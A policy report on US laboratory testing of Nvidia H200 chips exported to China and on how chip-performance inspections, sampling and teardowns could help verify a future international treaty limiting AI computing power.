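Firmware can change a chip's clock speed, switch on idle cores or unlock an instruction without changing its wiring. Two chips with identical circuits but different firmware therefore look the same in all of these images, whether the inspector is looking for one altered cell or a large block.

The firmware may not be on the die, since it can sit in a separate memory chip or load from the host computer at start-up. If it is on the die, the images usually show the memory cells but not their contents, because flash memory stores data as electric charge and working memory loses its data when the power goes off. An inspector could in principle read code from the layout if the factory built it permanently into the circuits. The owner can also install new firmware after the inspection.

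## The US laboratory test for H200 exports to China

Images can't show how fast a chip runs with its firmware loaded, so an inspector also has to test it while it is running. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has required a test of this kind before a company can sell Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip in China. An independent laboratory in the United States must first review every shipment.

The rule loosened the controls overall. Before January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse a licence to export such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a declared TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP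 of about 20,900 based on AMD's published speed. That is less than 1 per cent below the limit, so a small measurement error could affect whether the chip qualifies for case-by-case review.

### What the exporter reports

The exporter must give BIS five figures for the chip:

- its TPP
- its total memory bandwidth, counting memory both inside and outside the package
- its interconnect bandwidth, which is the rate at which it exchanges data with everything else, in both directions
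- the amount of memory in the package
- its peak power consumption when running at its maximum TPP

An exporter must include in the memory bandwidth figure any traffic between chip and memory that it leaves out of the interconnect bandwidth figure. The interconnect figure also excludes links to other chips in the same package. At least for this rule, that exclusion answers the question that arose in 2022 about the fast connection between the two dies of Biren's BR100.

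The exporter must also explain any change in the model's specifications since it launched or last shipped. This could alert BIS if a company altered a chip but kept its product name. Because the requirement relies on the company to report changes to the specifications, it wouldn't reveal a capability that they never listed.

Most of the other conditions have nothing to do with the chip's speed, and the laboratory does not check them. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, that they will not exceed half of the US sales of the same chip, and that the chips are not for military use. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and list certain customers who will use the chips remotely.

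### Choosing and paying the laboratory

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its fee. It must also have the expertise to check the exporter's figures. TechInsights, which has done much of the public work on Huawei's chips, could not qualify because it is based in Ottawa.

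The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its explanation of the rule that laboratories must have no ties to manufacturers or suppliers. The binding text is narrower because it forbids a laboratory from owning part of the exporter but does not expressly forbid the exporter from owning part of the laboratory.

The exporter also chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it. A laboratory that often refused certificates could therefore lose customers to a more lenient one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to published standards and need a professional licence. The rule sets no testing standard and does not require laboratories to be accredited.

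Before the chips leave the country, the laboratory certifies that the application describes their capabilities accurately, and the exporter sends the certificate to BIS. BIS can approve the licence before the test if the exporter promises to submit the certificate later. The rule does not require the laboratory to tell BIS when chips fail, so an exporter could in principle take a failed batch to another laboratory.

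BIS can revoke a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason, for instance by writing to an exporter or posting guidance on its website. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they tell BIS that they have chosen another. The threat of revocation is a strong deterrent to carelessness, provided BIS finds out about it. It could also discourage a laboratory from being strict if officials wanted the sales to go ahead. BIS has also promised to check exporters' certifications routinely, using any method it thinks appropriate, so it could retest chips itself.

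### A weak benchmark can pass any chip

The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory size and two bandwidths are "at or below the specifications described in the license application". A benchmark is poorly suited to this because it gives only a lower bound on the chip's performance.

Suppose a chip has a real TPP of 24,000, but its exporter declares 15,832. If the laboratory's program reaches 65 per cent of the chip's peak, the laboratory measures 15,600 and the chip passes. A better program might have exposed the false figure, so an exporter that wants to stay under a limit benefits from a poor benchmark.

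A chip with an accurately declared rating could also fail the test. If the H200's results varied with the test conditions as much as the H800's did, a long 16-bit test with random numbers would give a TPP of about 12,200, and an 8-bit integer test with zeros would give about 16,000, which is above its declared rating. The rule doesn't specify the input numbers, the length of the test or the clock speed, and it allows no margin for error.

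A laboratory might argue that it doesn't need to run a benchmark for TPP at all. The rule uses the definition of TPP in the older technical notes, under which a chip's speed is the highest the manufacturer claims. Read literally, this would let the laboratory simply check Nvidia's data sheet. That would defeat the purpose of an independent test, and BIS surely did not intend it, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

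The test is much better at detecting a substituted chip. Nvidia's newer B200 has a declared TPP of 36,000. If someone relabelled B200s as H200s, a benchmark that reached only 60 per cent of their peak would give 21,600, which is well above the H200's declared rating and above the eligibility limit. The laboratory could refuse the certificate on that result alone.

### Putting a ceiling on the speed

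The laboratory needs evidence that a chip cannot exceed its stated speed, and BIS has not said what evidence would be sufficient. For the H200, the laboratory could start with the calculation other researchers have used to check Nvidia's ratings. The H200 uses the H100's die design, with 132 of the die's 144 streaming multiprocessors enabled, and each one does 2,048 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 16-bit precision.

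132 × 2,048 × 2 × 1.83 billion cycles per second ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

Multiplying by 16 gives the declared TPP of about 15,800. The table shows how the result changes with more generous assumptions.

| Multiprocessors enabled | Clock speed (GHz) | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1.83 | 15,800 |
| 132 | 2.00 | 17,300 |
| 144 | 1.83 | 17,300 |
| 144 | 2.00 | 18,900 |
| 144 | 2.23 | 21,000 |

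Even with every multiprocessor switched on, the H200 would need a clock 22 per cent faster than the one used to calculate its rating to reach the eligibility limit of 21,000. The laboratory could therefore show fairly easily that the chip is below the limit. Showing that it does not exceed its rating of 15,832 is harder, because one extra multiprocessor or a slightly higher clock would put it above that figure.

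A microbenchmark can count the enabled multiprocessors. The tester writes a job that fills one multiprocessor completely and runs many copies at once. If 132 copies finish together but adding a 133rd roughly doubles the total time, because it has to wait for a free multiprocessor, then the chip has 132 available. The test doesn't show whether someone could switch on the other 12.

As with the H20, Nvidia would need to tell the laboratory confidentially how it limits the chip. The laboratory could then try to exceed those limits on a few samples. It should also record the firmware version, since the result applies only to that version. If the chip accepts only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, buyers would find it hard to raise the speed later without Nvidia's help.

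Work per cycle is the least certain part of the calculation, so the laboratory would also have to search for undocumented number formats.

Power consumption would be a useful cross-check on the speed a chip can sustain, though not on its theoretical maximum. Oddly, the rule requires the exporter to report peak power but does not require the laboratory to confirm that the figure is not understated.

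The laboratory could also buy H200s in the United States and compare them with the chips bound for China. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States, so reference chips should be easy to find. Matching results would suggest that Nvidia had not made a special version for export. The comparison would miss a capability hidden in both versions, but Nvidia would have little reason to hide extra speed from American customers who would pay for it.

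The upper limit on memory bandwidth is easier to determine. The laboratory can count the memory stacks by X-ray, identify the parts and multiply the total width of their connections by the highest data rate that both the processor and the memory support.

### How many chips to test

The Bureau of Industry and Security allows the laboratory to test a representative sample of a batch instead of every chip, but does not say how large the sample should be. The laboratory needs a larger sample if it wants to catch altered chips that are rarer in the batch.

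A shipment of 10,000 chips might contain 100 (1 per cent) that have been altered. If the laboratory picks 300 chips (3 per cent) at random, each altered chip has a 97 per cent chance of being left out. The chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97 to the power of 100, or 5 per cent, so the laboratory has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

If only 0.1 per cent are altered, that is 10 chips. A sample of 2,600 has a 74 per cent chance of missing any one of them, so the chance of missing all 10 is 0.74 to the power of 10, which is again about 5 per cent.

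| Altered chips in 10,000 | Sample for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | about 30 |
| 100 (1%) | about 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

The size of the shipment has little effect on the sample needed when altered chips are fairly common. Even for 600,000 chips with 1 per cent altered, a sample of about 300 is enough. Checking a few large shipments would therefore take much less testing than checking many small ones. If a full test took ten minutes and a server could test eight chips at once, the laboratory could check 300 chips in a little over six hours and 2,600 in just over two days.

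These figures assume that the test always detects an altered chip. If it detected only half of them, the laboratory would need a sample of about 600 instead of 300 to catch alterations to 1 per cent of the chips. The laboratory must also choose the chips itself from the whole shipment, because even a large sample would be worthless if the exporter could set aside the altered ones first. The rule has no procedure for sealing a tested shipment or recording serial numbers, so someone could also swap chips after the test.

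A sample of 300 is probably large enough for controlling computing power. If 0.1 per cent of the chips were secretly twice as fast, the shipment would contain only 0.1 per cent more computing power than the exporter declared. Rare alterations matter more for security, because one sabotaged or bugged chip can do harm. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the rule, describes the testing as verifying both "performance and security". The rule itself sets no security test for the chip.

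Testing more chips won't reveal a capability that they all share if the test doesn't look for it. If all 10,000 chips have an undocumented fast mode, a laboratory that runs only the documented formats will get normal results from every chip. It would learn more by examining three chips in depth than by repeating the same benchmark on thousands. A sensible plan would combine a quick speed test on a few hundred chips with a long search for hidden modes and spare circuits on a few.

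### The tests and shipments so far

By December 2026, apparently neither BIS nor Nvidia had named the laboratory or laboratories that did the testing. Exporters must give BIS the laboratory's name and address, so the government should know. No test method, sample size or results were public either. In its report for the quarter ending 26 July, Nvidia refers only to "an inspection process in the United States", which could mean anything from a thorough benchmark to a check of the labels.

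In late February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

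China was also restricting the chips. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licences were understood to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia told investors that it had been unable to sell all the chips it had licences for. It had taken a $0.4 billion charge for H200s and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

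Nvidia reports its sales in dollars rather than numbers of chips. In the quarter to 26 July, its sales of Hopper chips to China were less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. Reuters' *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* gives a price of about $27,000 per H200, which would mean fewer than 33,000 chips.

In the quarter to 25 October, sales rose to $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the same price, that would be about 89,000 chips. The number of H200s may differ because the price was nearly a year old and the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products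 to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with a Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $27,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion, nearly seven times the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not have counted some of them as sold by 25 October, or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

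The discrepancy matters for the test because US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. If the 600,000 chips went to Hong Kong under the January rule, they should all have gone through the laboratory process first. If they went in shipments of 10,000 and the laboratories sampled 300 from each, the laboratories would have tested 18,000 chips. There is no public account of testing on that scale.

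The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its chip controls again on 19 November but seems to have left the laboratory test unchanged. None of the main changes that Morrison Foerster lists concerns the test, and BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) doesn't mention it.

The November rule adds another reason to get a chip's rating right. Companies now need a licence to supply chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to customers headquartered in China or certain other countries. The H200's declared TPP is 15,832, so 758 of them would cross that threshold. If the real figure were 10 per cent higher, 690 would be enough.

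### A safeguard or a customs stop

In public, the government has mostly argued for selling the chips. In the January press release, Kessler said that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. According to Reuters, the administration also argues that exports give Chinese competitors such as Huawei less reason to redouble their efforts to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. For the test itself, BIS argues that a laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer will produce credible results. Independent testing is an improvement on the earlier rules, which relied on the manufacturer's word.

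Many critics worry more about how many chips China gets and who uses them. In January, IAPS estimated that the cap on exports was about 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly two years of Chinese production. Saif Khan, a White House official under President Biden, told Reuters that the rule would allow about two million. IAPS also argues that BIS has almost no leverage over the buyers once the chips are in China.

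Reports about the approved buyers support that concern. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a company the Commerce Department had cleared to buy H200s. Reporters found no sign of activity at its listed address, and corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions. Laboratory tests of the chips would not reveal either fact about the buyer.

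Another criticism is that the test exists largely to bring the chips into the United States. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licences for shipping it directly from there to China. The chips must therefore enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive.

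The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way to apply the tariff, and IAPS explains it similarly. Nvidia told investors that the chips incur the tariff because its licences require inspection in the United States, but it does not confirm that this is the purpose of the requirement. It also said that it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers.

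The critics are probably right about the location, since an American laboratory could run the same benchmarks in Taiwan without shipping the chips across the Pacific. Testing in the United States does make it easier for BIS to visit the laboratory and seize suspicious chips, but the tariff explains the requirement at least as well. The tariff has raised much less than the maximum of $6.75 billion that IAPS estimated. Even if it applied to the full sale price, Nvidia's reported sales for the two quarters would have brought in at most about $820 million.

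The testing requirement was designed to collect a tariff, but the test could still be useful, depending on what the laboratories measure. BIS could publish the sample sizes and an outline of the method without revealing Nvidia's designs. But it would have reason to keep some details secret, because a dishonest exporter could use them to work out what the laboratories don't check.

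## What these methods could contribute to verifying a compute treaty

The test for the H200 covers chips that an American company designed and wants to sell. Under a treaty limiting AI computing power, governments would have to check each other's chips. The government under inspection might control the chipmaker, the factory and the firmware, and it would usually want its chips to look slow.

No compute treaty exists, but researchers have published several plans for verifying one. The plans mainly cover where chips are and what they are running, and tend to treat each chip's speed as known.

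### How the proposals use declared ratings

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to catch secret training runs, the long calculations that produce AI models. Chips would carry firmware that occasionally saves a record of the part of the model they are training, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the owner's chips. Finding one chip with a record from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

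The number of chips to inspect depends on how many the run would occupy, which depends on how fast each chip is. Shavit uses Nvidia's rating for the H100, about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations would occupy 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, each inspection has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a record of the run. Inspectors therefore need 771 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

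If the chips are faster than declared, the run needs fewer of them, so the same 771 inspections are more likely to miss it. The table shows the results of Shavit's formula for chips of different true speeds.

| True speed | Chips needed for a year | Chance of catching the run |
|---|---|---|
| As declared | 314 | 90% |
| 10% faster | 285 | 88% |
| Twice as fast | 157 | 68% |
| Four times as fast | 79 | 44% |
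| 6.7 times as fast | 47 | 29% |

The last row uses the ratio between the ratings of the H100 and the H20, which share a die design. A 10 per cent error hardly matters. Shavit also leaves some margin by assuming that training uses every operation a chip can perform, which real runs never do. But a chip with most of its capability hidden would badly weaken the plan, and the inspections wouldn't reveal it, because inspectors check the serial number, collect the saved records and look for physical tampering but don't measure the chip's speed.

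*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes another method, compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run and shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden one. An operator whose chips were secretly twice as fast as declared could report 95 hours of permitted work in every 100, finish it in 47.5 and have 52.5 hours to spare instead of 5. Inspectors could re-run some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, but this would not expose the extra speed if they used the same type of chip in the same slow mode, because the jobs would take as long as the operator had claimed.

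Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also define an AI chip by the US export-control criteria, which include total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Under the US technical notes, the highest speed the maker claims counts as the chip's speed. A treaty that copied these rules could let a country keep a fast chip out of inspections by declaring a low figure.

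Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- taps that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would help inspectors work out whether a data centre's declared jobs account for all its activity. To do this, inspectors have to estimate how fully a job should use the chips and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list making these estimates from the cluster's specifications as an unsolved problem. If the specifications understate the chips' peak speed, the estimate of how fully a job uses them will be wrong by the same factor.

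*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors check whether a data centre uses only approved chip models. This check works if someone has already established what each model can do.

A treaty might also exempt chips that can run finished models but are too inefficient to train new ones. Scher and Thiergart doubt that most current products would qualify. They think developers could probably adapt Amazon's Inferentia chips for training without much effort, although chips that perform operations in a fixed order might be harder to adapt. Such an exemption would require chip testing, but a benchmark alone wouldn't be enough. If a laboratory tries to train a model on the chip and fails, a more determined team might still succeed, perhaps by using other chips for the operations this one can't perform.

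### Taking a new accelerator through an inspection

Suppose a country declares 100,000 units of a new accelerator. The die has 60 cores, 50 of them enabled, and each core does 4,096 16-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle at up to 2 billion cycles per second. The declared speed is 50 × 4,096 × 2 × 2 billion ≈ 819 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 13,100.

The table sets out a possible procedure and separates published proposals from inferences based on how laboratories already test chips.

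| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The country reports its chips and their technical details | Scher and Thiergart propose reporting numbers and locations; the technical details are an inference |
| Design review | Inspectors study the chip's design | Scher and Thiergart propose this for built-in controls; using it to check speed is an inference |
| Selection | Inspectors choose chips from factories and data centres | Shavit and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* |
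| Benchmark | Inspectors measure speed in every format | Inference |
| Teardown | Inspectors open some of the same chips | Inference, though Scher and Thiergart propose checking a few chips against their design |
| Later samples | Inspectors compare new chips with the first ones | Inference |

Besides the five figures in the US export rule, the declaration should cover the speed in every number format, the highest clock speed, the firmware version and the way the maker disabled the other ten cores. Each answer would be a specific claim that inspectors could try to disprove. If they later found an undeclared format, the country would have broken the reporting rules even if it had never used the format.

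Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors review the chip's design and confirm that a few randomly selected chips match it, to make sure that no one has planted a way around the circuits that report on or restrict the chip's use. The same review could help to establish the chip's speed. Designers describe what a chip does in code, using a hardware description language, and software turns the code into a layout. Inspectors could use the code to find out which formats a matrix unit handles, which would be much harder to do from the layout.

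Inspectors would then need to know that the code describes the chip they are inspecting. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to this code as another unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, inspectors could compare the chip with its layout file and use microbenchmarks to check whether its behavior matches the code.

Shavit proposes random selection from a directory of chip owners. Inspectors could visit the data centre, or its operator could send the chosen servers to a neutral site after removing the storage drives. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests sampling at the factory, possibly midway through production. A neutral site is better for speed tests because inspectors can control the power supply and cooling and keep the chip for several days.

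Inspectors would run their own benchmarks, but a new accelerator may work only with its maker's compiler and drivers, which could limit its speed. Inspectors would therefore need the documentation for the chip's machine instructions. They should also record the clock speed and power draw in every test. If their best 16-bit result were 700 trillion operations per second, the chip's TPP would be at least 11,200 (700 × 16).

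The inspectors would then open a few of the chips they had tested. If photographs confirm that each chip has 60 cores, its TPP could be at most about 15,700 at the declared clock speed. If the inspectors also find that the maker has permanently cut the connections to ten cores, that limit falls to the declared 13,100. Both limits hold only if each core does no more per cycle than the country says, so the inspectors would also have to trace the circuits of one core.

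Inspectors would need to do most of this work only once for each design. They could keep several tested chips under seal and compare later samples with them using a short speed test, an infrared photograph and a firmware check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on nuclear material as a precedent. If a later chip didn't match the sealed ones, inspectors would repeat the full examination.

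The short speed test would add little work to a large inspection programme. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming there are 10 million chips worldwide. A server that could test eight chips at once in ten minutes would get through them all in about 200 days. Transporting the chips would take much more work than testing them.

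### Special samples and later changes to software

A country could try to give inspectors slower chips than the ones it uses. Inspectors should therefore choose the chips themselves, by serial number, and give the country little time to prepare. Scher and Thiergart warn that a determined state could fake ordinary serial numbers, so they suggest identifying each chip by a secret key or by a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny random variations in manufacturing.

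Taking samples from both factories and data centres would make this kind of cheating harder. A chip taken midway through production may not yet have had some of its cores disabled by fuses, so inspectors can see what the design is capable of. A chip from a data centre shows what the country is using, and the country would have to explain any difference between the two.

Even a genuine sample can become misleading if the owner later installs faster firmware. Shavit proposes that chips accept only firmware with a valid digital signature and block a return to earlier versions. Chips might also have to report their firmware version remotely before an inspection, because an owner could otherwise install the approved firmware just before the inspectors arrived. These measures are meant to protect the records of a chip's activity, but they could also protect a limit on its speed.

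The protection depends on who signs the firmware. A chipmaker that cooperates with its government could secretly sign a faster version. Shavit acknowledges that collusion between chipmakers and chip owners may be an important worry when inspecting powerful states.

It would be safer to count each chip at the highest speed its hardware allows, unless the country can show that it has permanently disabled part of that capacity. Unlike Nvidia with the H20, a government hiding capacity from its treaty partners would gain from unlocking its chips.

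A hidden mode is also hard to keep secret once it is in use, because engineers have to write software for it and the people training models need to know it exists. Whistleblowers or interviews might reveal a mode that the laboratory missed. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the mode and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

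### Secrecy, destroyed chips and close results

A laboratory that can verify a chip can also learn how to copy parts of it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the design review to a small group of experts from each country, working under strict information security. They consider stronger measures for inspectors who see the code in a data centre, such as requiring these inspectors to live on site and restricting their contact with home. They argue that the secrets might be out of date within months or a couple of years if AI is advancing quickly. Chip designs probably stay valuable for longer, because a later product can reuse the same core.

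Inspectors can also work with less information. The Bochum researchers' comparison needed only part of each layout file. To check a speed rating, inspectors may need even less: the number of active cores, the work each one does per cycle, and proof that any other cores are permanently off. The inspected country could show them the detailed design of one core at its own site and let them take away only the result.

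A treaty inspection would reveal more about Chinese chips than about American ones. Nvidia sells its chips around the world, so a Chinese laboratory can take one apart without a treaty, but Huawei's accelerators are harder to get outside China. China might reasonably ask for something in return for giving up more secrecy.

The cost of the destroyed chips is a much smaller obstacle. At the H200's reported price of about $27,000, 20 chips would cost $540,000, while the country's 100,000 would cost $2.7 billion. The more serious problem is that inspectors can't open the chips that remain in use. They could use infrared photographs and X-rays to check that those chips have the same large blocks as the destroyed ones, but not that every small circuit is identical. Even on a destroyed chip, checking every cell could take decades of microscope time, so inspectors would have to concentrate on a few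 cores.

Results close to a limit are hard to interpret because the tests produce a range. In the example, the benchmark shows that each chip has a TPP of at least 11,200, and the ceiling is 15,700 if the ten unused cores can be switched back on. If the treaty caps the country's total at 1.5 billion TPP, its 100,000 chips are under the cap at their declared rating (about 1.31 billion) but over it at the ceiling (1.57 billion).

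The treaty could let the country resolve the doubt either by permanently disabling the spare cores or by counting its chips at the ceiling and retiring about 4,600 of them. This is easier under a cap on the national total than under a limit on each chip, because a small error in the rating has only a small effect on the total.

An uncertainty of 20 per cent is also small compared with others in a treaty. Shavit calculates sample sizes only for catching runs at least twice as large as the limit. A record saved before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation, and inspectors would be very unlikely to find one saved just afterwards. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two months of progress has about the same effect as 20 per cent more computing. Laboratories should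 therefore spend more effort looking for chips that are several times faster than declared than on making their estimates a few per cent more precise.

### Who should run the laboratory

National laboratories could start soonest, since a government needs no agreement to study the foreign chips it can obtain. The government also keeps its methods secret, which makes them harder to evade. But the other side can easily reject a finding by its rival's laboratory. Baker and colleagues see the same weakness in national intelligence, which other countries find hard to verify. A national laboratory also can't choose its samples freely, because the country it suspects controls the chips.

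Commercial laboratories already have much of the equipment and experience, and they have published findings that embarrassed both Chinese and Western companies. But they depend on paying clients, and China is unlikely to accept TechInsights as a neutral judge after listing it as an unreliable entity. Commercial laboratories might be more useful as contractors who train inspectors or repeat a test when two governments disagree.

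In a joint laboratory, experts from both countries would test the same chip at the same time. Each team could inspect the other's test programs and bring its own instruments. This arrangement would make results hard to fake and limit how many people see the design. But the two sides could deadlock, with no one to settle the dispute. They could reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand on the clock speed, the input numbers and the allowance for measurement error, none of which the US export rule specifies.

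An international agency would suit a treaty with many members. Shavit suggests that a consortium of governments monitor chip production on behalf of the others, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites. Shavit's 232,000 inspections a year would need about 232 inspectors if each handled 1,000 chips; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. But an agency would take time to build, and more countries would have access to its secrets. The experts needed for a teardown are concentrated in countries that make or study advanced chips, so the agency might depend on staff from the countries it was inspecting.

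A joint laboratory at a neutral site looks like the best choice for a treaty between the United States and China. Each country could check the results privately at its own national laboratory. If many countries joined, an international agency could take over the routine comparisons and leave full teardowns to a small team.

Whoever runs the chip laboratory, its inspectors should not reveal everything they test for. Shavit notes that the IAEA keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret so that cheaters can't prepare for all of them. The laboratory could agree on its main speed tests publicly and keep part of its search for hidden formats secret.

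### Counting chips and checking their use

Knowing each chip's precise speed is of little use if no one knows how many chips there are. In the example, the spare cores could add at most 20 per cent to the country's declared computing power, while another 100,000 secret chips would add 100 per cent.

Counting new chips is easier than finding old ones. In 2023 Shavit estimated that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Inspectors could watch their production lines and track each wafer through packaging to the chip's final owner. By then, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips without this tracking. Scher and Thiergart would start with owners' reports, visits to count the chips and cameras to check that none are removed. They expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, although they would also have intelligence agencies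 do that.

Teardowns can support the count by revealing the area of the die, which inspectors can use with the yield to calculate how many chips a factory's wafers should have produced. A teardown can also show that a country's list of suppliers is incomplete, as one did when TechInsights found TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators. If inspectors found a die from a process that no declared factory used, they would know to look for another factory.

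Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, because a country can use the same chip for a permitted job or a forbidden one. Shavit's saved records and most of the layers in Baker and colleagues' plan are meant to show this. Inspectors could benchmark a chip to measure how much power it draws at full speed, which would help them interpret a data centre's power meters. If the data centre drew far more power than its declared chips should need, it might contain undeclared chips, or its declared chips might have a hidden fast mode. Scher and Thiergart warn that mixing chips of different ages or types makes such comparisons difficult.

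Some restrictions on use would depend more on a chip's links to other chips than on its speed. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and very slow links outside it. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Laboratories could measure the links and look for hidden ones, as they could have done for Biren's BR100. Inspectors and cameras would still have to check that no one rewired the groups later.

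### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have not publicly taken up any of this. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and don't mention inspections, verification or limits on chips.

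Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. Before travelling to China that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep humans in control and set up the incident channel. He mentioned tests of AI models, not of chips.

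Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day the United States tightened its chip controls again. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned such an agreement. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

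A treaty on computing power looks distant. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the United States and China to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, not to negotiate comprehensive rules. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says in Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. At the first official talks on AI, in 2024, Chinese officials quickly turned the discussion to US export controls.

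Governments can develop these methods before a treaty exists. Shavit recommends that companies practise chip inspections with nonprofits and government bodies, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes in which some participants try to defeat the checks. A government could run a similar test of speed ratings on chips it already owns. One team would use firmware to hide cores or a number format, and another would try to find what was hidden using benchmarks and a teardown. The results would show how often inspectors miss a hidden capability, which no one has yet measured for a large AI chip.
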